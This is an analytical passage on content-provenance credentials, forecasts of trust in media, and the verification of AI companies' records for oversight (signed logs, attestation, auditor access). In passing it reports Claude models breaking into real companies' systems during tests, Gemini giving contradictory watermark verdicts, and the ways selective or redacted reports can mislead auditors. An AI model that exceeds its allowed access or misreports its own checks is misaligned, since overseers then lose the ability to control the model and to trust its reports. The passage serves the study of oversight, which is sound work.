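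The forecast was far too high for text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from a public web archive and corrected for errors in AI-detection software. The share was 11.6 percent on the best-connected sites, such as large platforms and global institutions, and 27.5 percent on the least connected, such as small businesses and personal pages. The share is higher among new articles. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts it at about half, using three detectors on a sample of 55,400 English-language articles, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that it has stayed near that level since early 2025. No comparable measurement seems to exist for video,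 the subject of the original guess.

The two studies imply different forecasts. Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of pages has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that pace it would reach 90 percent in late 2034, eight years later than predicted. But if AI's share of new articles stays at half, its share of all pages should eventually level off near half too. Someone extrapolating from only one of these studies could be confident in a forecast that is very wrong.

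A good forecast of trust needs a threshold, a date and a named source that will be used to check it. The main public forecasting sites appear to have no open question on how many genuine pictures will reach people with a signature, or on how much people will believe those without one.

### Coverage in 2035

IPTC's monthly crawl is the only regular measure of credentials on news sites, but it is a poor basis for extrapolation. The share of images with a credential rose from 0.22 percent in July 2026 to 0.54 percent in November. If it kept growing by the same factor every four months, every news image would have a credential before the end of 2028. If it kept adding the same number of percentage points, the share would be about 9 percent in late 2035. The July figure, which both projections depend on, comes from 15 images, one of which had a broken record because the file was changed after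 signing.

A better method is to estimate each stage that a recording has to pass, starting with the phone. California's rule for new devices starts in January 2028, eight years before the end of 2035. If Americans replace a fifth of the phones in use each year, 0.8 to the power of 8, or 17 percent, of those in use at the end of 2035 will predate the rule. A few owners will switch signing off. In much of Africa and South Asia, the share of phones that sign will be far lower, because the law does not cover phones made only for other markets.

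Editing and publishing software comes next, then the platforms and finally the screen. California's law will require large platforms to let users inspect provenance data, but a link in a menu might be enough to comply. Platforms would probably decide for themselves whether to show an icon that people see without looking for it. The table gives low, middle and high guesses for genuine photographs and videos that Americans see on large platforms at the end of 2035.

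| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device signs the recording | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Editing and publishing software keeps the record | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| The platform keeps it | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| The viewer sees a mark without searching | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Coverage | under 1% | 16% | 65% |

The same law and the same few companies affect every stage, so a bad result at one stage makes a bad result at the next more likely. Multiplying all the low guesses together, or all the high ones, therefore exaggerates the range less than it would if the stages were independent.

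Past systems suggest a similar middle figure. Five years after the legal deadline, slightly more than half of American phone calls arrive signed. If half of genuine recordings kept their credentials and a third of those had a visible mark, coverage would be about 17 percent. Web encryption did much better, reaching 95 percent in about five years, but browser makers could warn visitors about every unencrypted site. Apple, Google or Meta could put similar warnings on unsigned pictures, which would lead to roughly the figures in the high column. The low column describes a failure like that of signatures that needed a smart card.

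At 16 percent coverage, signing hardly changes how much trust an unsigned picture deserves. Suppose that 80 percent of pictures are genuine (*g* = 0.8), that the share of fakes carrying a label rises from a third today to 40 percent in 2035, and that 2 percent of fakes have false signatures by then. The trust that an unmarked picture deserves would fall from 0.86 to 0.85. If cheap generation of fakes lowers *g* to 0.6, the 2035 figure would be 0.68. In the middle case, nearly all of the damage to unsigned media therefore comes from the increase in fakes, not from signing. Credentials would still be worth having if *g* fell to 0.6, because a signed picture would deserve a trust of 0.92.

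In some places, coverage will be much higher than the national figure. Coverage of news agency photographs on newspapers' own websites could pass 50 percent, and Norwegian newsrooms may reach that level first. People could start to find a missing credential odd in places like these.

### Six forecasts with dates

The probabilities in the table are this reference's own judgements. All of them concern events that somebody could check.

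| Forecast | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The standard camera mode on the newest top-priced iPhone and Samsung Galaxy phone sold in California signs unedited photographs by default | 31 December 2028 | 65% |
| IPTC finds Content Credentials in at least 5 percent of the news images in one of its crawls | 31 December 2028 | 30% |
| If somebody repeats *The Washington Post*'s test with a genuine signed photograph, at least four of the eight platforms let viewers open the credential | 31 December 2028 | 55% |
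| One of the ten largest American car or home insurers publicly refuses claim photographs that lack a valid proof of origin | 31 December 2030 | 35% |
| A serving head of government calls a recording fake although it has a valid credential from a camera or a major news agency | 31 December 2030 | 70% |
| Gallup's yearly poll shows a gap of at least 25 points between Democrats and Republicans in trust in the mass media | The 2035 poll | 75% |

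California's law makes the phone forecast likely, but courts or legislators could delay the law, and manufacturers might try to comply with something weaker than a signature. The IPTC forecast requires roughly a ninefold rise in two years. One large delivery network or publishing system could cause that rise by preserving credentials, and AI companies' signatures on illustrations would also count towards it. The platform test depends on how strictly California enforces its rule for platforms. Companies may keep the data but make it hard to find.

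Insurers lose money to forged pictures of dented cars, and they can reject unsigned photographs as medieval courts could reject claims without a charter. But they also lose customers if they turn away people with old phones, which is the main reason the probability that they will require signed photographs is only 35 percent. The forecast that a leader will deny a signed recording is the safest of the five with an earlier date, since leaders already dismiss awkward footage and the forecast requires only one such denial. Gallup's measure of the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' trust in the media was 43 points in 2025. A change of president could narrow it, because a party's view of the press often depends on whom the press is criticising.

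If these probabilities are well calibrated, about three of the six forecasts should come true. If five or six do, credentials probably spread faster and politics probably stayed more divided than the table assumes. Readers can grade the forecasts with the Brier score.

### Odds for the three outcomes

The odds below are also this reference's own estimates. They concern how the public in rich democracies will treat recordings of disputed political events in 2035, and they assume a 20 percent chance that coverage on large platforms will have passed one half by then.

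| Outcome in 2035 | If coverage passes one half (20%) | If it does not (80%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared belief is restored | 20% | 7% | 10% |
| Society divides by access to verification | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| Little changes | 30% | 68% | 60% |

Trust will most likely change little by 2035 because a credential has to clear many obstacles before it affects an argument. It has to survive four stages, viewers have to notice it, and they have to care more about where a picture came from than about whom it embarrasses. Each of the earlier systems overcame some of these obstacles, but only those with a gatekeeper who could turn people away overcame most of them, and family group chats have no such gatekeeper.

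Division gets 30 percent because it only needs coverage to be high for some people and low for others, which uneven phone replacement, separate national laws and closed systems such as Apple's will tend to produce. In the two-group example, the witness loses 11 points if viewers are careful and nearly 50 if they generalise from their own feeds. For now, real viewers don't care much about missing marks, which protects people like her. They would quickly lose that protection if platforms began to print warnings beside unsigned pictures, which platforms might do for good reasons after a damaging fake.

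Restored belief gets only 10 percent because doubt about the file is the smaller part of political disagreement in most cases where the two could be separated. Restored belief is most likely if signatures name a camera and no publisher, since these might let a bystander's video convince people as Darnella Frazier's did, even without footage from other cameras to confirm it. The result of the experiment comparing the camera's name with the publisher's would be a good reason to raise or lower the estimate.

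The experiment with signed and unsigned genuine pictures side by side matters as much for the 30 percent odds of division. If belief in the unsigned pictures fell by more than five points when most of the others were signed, the odds of division should rise to about 40 percent, mostly by lowering the odds of little change. A fall of less than one point would justify putting the odds of division at about 20 percent.

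Courts, insurers and news desks are a separate case because they can refuse recordings they doubt, employ people to check them, and see enough of them to learn what a missing credential usually means. There is perhaps a 60 percent chance that by 2035 most large newsrooms and insurers in rich countries will routinely ask why a recording has no proof of origin. Staff will often be asking a witness with an old phone, and how they treat her will depend on whether they accept "my phone doesn't do that" as an explanation.

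## What this means for the oversight of AI

Newsrooms and insurers that ask for proof of origin mostly want to know whether a picture is genuine. People who oversee AI also have to judge chat transcripts, internal documents and test results, and the company they oversee often holds the only complete copy. The table shows what authentication could add for each group of overseers.

| Who oversees AI | What they mostly rely on | What authentication could add | What it would leave open |
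|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Copies of chats, company files, testimony | Proof that a copy matches the company's record | Whether the company handed over everything |
| Regulators | Companies' own reports and incident notices | Proof of who filed what, and when | Whether the filing is accurate |
| Auditors | Logs, test results, interviews with staff | Proof that nobody has changed a log, and of which model took a test | Who chose the logs and the tests |
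| Journalists | Screenshots, leaks, witnesses | The origin of a chat or document | What the source left out |
| Voters | News reports and short clips | The publisher's name | Whether to believe the publisher |

### Screenshots, leaks and incident reports

In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written answers above its American search results, and people posted screenshots of the absurd ones. One genuine answer recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza. But a screenshot in which Google appeared to suggest that a depressed person jump off the Golden Gate Bridge was fake, and *The New York Times* corrected an article that had treated it as real. Forging such a screenshot takes a minute, because any web browser lets its user change the text on a page. Checking one is much harder, because the same question may produce a different answer an hour later.

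Companies can also cast doubt on genuine evidence. The family of Walter Huang, who died in a Tesla with Autopilot switched on, wanted to use recordings of Elon Musk saying that Tesla's cars could already drive themselves more safely than a person could. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that the recordings were genuine, and the judge proposed that Musk testify under oath about whether he had made the statements. A digital signature from the conference that filmed him might have made that testimony unnecessary.

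Leaked documents are harder to deny if somebody has signed them. In May 2024, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he had not known that its exit terms threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI such powers. Cryptographic signatures on internal files would make leaks even harder to deny, though they could also help a company trace the leaker.

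Public databases of AI incidents do little to separate genuine evidence from forgeries. Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, the best known, but each submission must cite a published report. Editors check that the event fits the database's definition of an incident, group reports of the same event, and describe the companies involved as alleged developers or deployers. They don't normally examine the original chat or file. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news stories. Both depend on reporters' checks, so a fake that deceives a reporter can end up in either database.

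Companies know much more about their own incidents than outsiders do, but they have a reason not to disclose them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a company that shares an incident bears the embarrassment alone, while everybody benefits from the lesson. It recommends a shared database that accepts anonymous reports.

It looks easy for AI companies to make chats verifiable, because they already run the servers. A company could let any user download a conversation as a signed record that includes the time and the model's version. A newspaper could then check the record against the company's public key, and the company could not plausibly call it a forgery. The record would have to include the whole conversation, because companies also argue that users provoke bad answers. In 2024, for example, OpenAI accused *The New York Times* of manipulating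 prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles. An AI company has little reason to give users evidence against itself, so a law would probably have to require these records.

### How a developer can prove what it did

Brundage and colleagues wanted AI companies to make verifiable claims, which they defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". They proposed tools such as audit trails, which log the steps in building and running a system. They compared these to the flight recorders on commercial aircraft, and noted that a standard for AI would have to consider completeness and protection against tampering separately.

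Protecting the log against tampering is the easier of the two, and engineers can do it much as they do for web certificates. Each new entry, such as a training run or a safety alert, includes a hash of the previous entry. The company regularly signs and timestamps the latest hash and gives a copy to an auditor, who can recompute the chain months later and check that it matches the copy.

Test results need something more, because a company could run a safety test on one model and sell another. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer, hash the software and model they have loaded, run the test and sign the result with a key built into the chip. Engineers call this attestation, and Apple's photograph servers rely on the same principle. *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper from Cambridge, describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks this way on a version of Llama,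 Meta's downloadable model. The prototype let the developer keep the model private from the auditor and the auditor keep the test questions private from the developer.

Attestation has the same weak point as authenticated cameras, because the company under examination usually controls the building where the chips are. In 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from such chips with cheap equipment attached to the computer's memory. Attestation is therefore good protection against a careless employee or a remote hacker, but less convincing when the owner has something to hide.

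The signatures also have to stay secure for as long as a dispute might last. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December 2026 American security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though with no immediate and widespread threat. If any such discovery applies to signature schemes, the companies whose logs need checking may be the first to know how to forge the signatures. Auditors can protect themselves by keeping their own copies of the hashes, which a company can't alter even if it can forge signatures.

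### Unaltered but incomplete

All these methods apply only to records that somebody chose to keep and hand over. Suppose a model misbehaves in one run out of ten, and its developer tests it in 50 batches of ten runs. About 17 batches will contain no misbehaviour by chance (0.9 to the power of 10 is 0.35). The developer could publish only those 17, with valid signatures, accurate timestamps and proof of which model took the test, and outsiders would see 170 runs without a fault.

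In a less extreme case, with no sign of bad faith, Anthropic published a redacted risk report in August 2026 that judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims that nobody intended, to be low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the fuller internal version for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' abilities were limited. But the examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A signature on the public report would have proved that every word came from Anthropic, but it would not have corrected the reader's impression of the monitoring.

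The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet" twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. "Less than two" and "roughly two" both describe that figure accurately but invite different reactions, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

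METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to study the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. That is a legitimate reason, since a published trick for training better models would speed up everybody. METR responded by printing a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. American lawyers similarly have to list each document they withhold from the other side, with a reason. A signed list of this kind would at least let readers see how much was withheld.

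A company may not know that its own records are incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet when they were supposed to be in a simulation. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. METR, an outside organization, requested files, and while collecting them in August, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If Anthropic had signed all 141,000 of the original transcripts, every signature would have been valid and the fourth incident would still have been missing.

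Auditors therefore need ways to check that a company's records are complete without relying on the company's own selection. If developers had to register each batch of tests with an outside log before running it, the 33 missing batches in the example would be obvious. A regulator could refuse unregistered results, as Chrome refuses certificates without log receipts. Auditors could also check records against computing power, which Brundage and colleagues wanted companies to measure in great detail for at least one project. If a company's chips ran for 100,000 hours and its logs account for 70,000, an auditor knows that 30,000 hours are missing from the logs, even without knowing what the chips were doing.

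Such checks need the company's consent unless a law requires them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, doubts that verification should come first. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove, and that outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. This is a fair criticism of any plan to sign everything, since a signature on "we consider the risk low" commits the company to very little. But the two approaches fit together reasonably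 well, because a published dataset is more useful if readers know that nobody altered it before it reached them.

### Asking an AI whether a picture is real

Overseers increasingly use AI to examine evidence, and its verdicts can be unreliable evidence themselves. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. *The Intercept*, an American news site, asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to look for the company's SynthID watermark. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* recounts three attempts on the same day:

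- Gemini first answered that SynthID showed Google's AI had probably generated or modified the picture, and the site published a story on that basis.
- After Google said it could not reproduce the result, the reporters asked again. Gemini did not mention SynthID and called the picture an authentic photograph. It also described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which fitted the other version.
- Less than an hour later, Gemini reported that according to SynthID the picture was not made with Google's AI.

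The second answer looks like a failure of the chatbot, which apparently never used the detector. The first and third can't both be right about the watermark, and nobody outside Google could tell which was wrong. Google's spokesperson kept asking for the exact prompt, but the newsroom had screenshots of the answers and hadn't kept the prompt. The reporters asked Google to check its own logs, and the company eventually said it had nothing to give them. A signed receipt for each check, identifying the file, the detector's raw result and the time, would have shown where the error was.

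None of this raised much doubt that the picture had been doctored. Reporters had the earlier version, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who had been there, said she was not crying. The White House did not dispute the doctoring, and a spokesperson said only that "the memes will continue".

Detectors that look for traces of AI without a watermark have a different weakness; they sometimes label genuine photographs as AI-generated. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five of them for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The test included 15 genuine photographs of the war between the United States and Iran, from sources such as Reuters. The tools labelled these as AI-generated in 10 of 75 verdicts, or about 13 percent.

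| Tool | Genuine photographs called AI (of 15) | Misleading copies caught (of 15) | Touched-up copies called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 12 | 93% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 14 | 80% |
| AI or Not | 1 | 15 | 87% |
| Sightengine | 0 | 5 | 27% |

The fifth tool, Hive, also made no mistakes on the genuine photographs but missed several of the misleading copies. Fifteen pictures from one war are too few to rank the tools, and the testers used the free or cheapest versions. Still, the differences matter to anyone acting on a result. If 80 percent of the pictures reaching an investigator are genuine and the rest are as misleading as NewsGuard's, a flag from ScamAI would be right only a third of the time, and one from AI or Not about 79 percent. The tools disagreed about 35 of the 45 images, so someone who wants a particular answer can usually find a tool that gives it.

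Citing an AI detector makes it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. People have already done this. After rumours that an Iranian missile had killed Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister posted a video of himself in a café. Users replied with a result from the detector Hive that gave a 96.9 percent probability that the video was AI-generated, and claimed this proved he was dead. Other pictures of the same café confirmed that the video was genuine. Blachez and colleagues think a filter that blurred the background probably misled the detector.

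AI companies now use models to check other models. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler filter had picked out of Anthropic's 481 million, and it found the four known incidents again, which is decent evidence that it can recognise that kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. The review may catch errors in the reasoning, but it provides little assurance because the assessment is partly about whether Claude can be trusted.

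### Companies that verify their own products

Google makes image generators, marks their output, sits on C2PA's steering committee and runs the detector that *The Intercept* used. OpenAI and Microsoft have similar combinations of roles. There is a good case for combining them. The company that generates a picture can mark it at creation, which is more reliable than trying to detect it later. If the company published its watermark key, forgers could adjust their fakes until they passed. The companies also have the engineers and bear the cost, and California requires the large ones to offer a detector.

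The objection is that the public can't verify what a company says about its detector's results. Nothing suggests that Google slanted its answer about the White House picture, but nobody outside the company could have found out if it had. A company could also prefer some mistakes to others, since it avoids bad press when its detector misses content made by its own AI.

Web certificates offer a useful precedent. In 2017, Google was pressing to remove Symantec's certificates from browsers while setting up as a certificate issuer itself. Despite this clear conflict of interest, anybody could read the evidence about Symantec in the public logs, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could examine the case for itself. The same approach would suggest that bodies that make no AI should keep the trust lists, as IPTC already does for news publishers, and that there should be more than one list, so that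 no single committee decides whose signature counts. Companies could lodge their watermark keys with an independent laboratory that would run a second check in disputed cases. A public agency could also send the detectors files whose origin it knows, every month and without warning, and publish the error rates. These tests could be small, since NewsGuard's audit used only 45 images.

Outside evaluators also have conflicts of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR's staff are too few and socially close to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. An accountant with such ties to a client would have to decline the audit. Some facts support this argument. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it made no redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team on the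 November assessment had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR admitted its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

But METR seems free to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR is much less free to show the evidence behind its conclusions. This matters because, as Cotra points out, outsiders can tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one only by reading the evidence. Access guaranteed by law would answer more of Gyges's objection than any signature could.

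### Oversight under each outcome

Public trust will most likely change little by 2035, but professional oversight could still improve a good deal. Courts can order companies to produce logs, and auditors can compare hashes, even if the public never checks a credential. Voters would still judge an alarming clip about AI by who shared it. Pressure for stricter laws would therefore depend on which sources people trust, and some people would believe a company that dismissed an incident.

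Renewed trust in media would help AI oversight most when the evidence is a recording or public statement. A chief executive could not dismiss a signed interview as fake, and both parties in a legislature might accept that an accident happened and argue about how to respond. But much of what matters about AI happens inside companies and is not filmed. Trust in published material could even do harm if people assumed that a signed but selective safety report was complete.

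The worst outcome for oversight would be for trust to depend on who has access to signing tools, because AI companies are among the organizations best equipped to sign their records. They would have signed logs and attested tests, while a teenager's parents, a contractor or a former employee might have only a few screenshots. An official who gave more weight to signed material would tend to side with the company without intending to.

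Regulators could place the burden of proof on whoever holds the better records. If a user shows a plausible screenshot of a harmful chat, the regulator could presume it genuine unless the company produces its own log of the conversation. An honest company could disprove a forgery in minutes. The rule would need an exception for chats the company deleted at the user's request, and a penalty for companies that deleted other chats too quickly.
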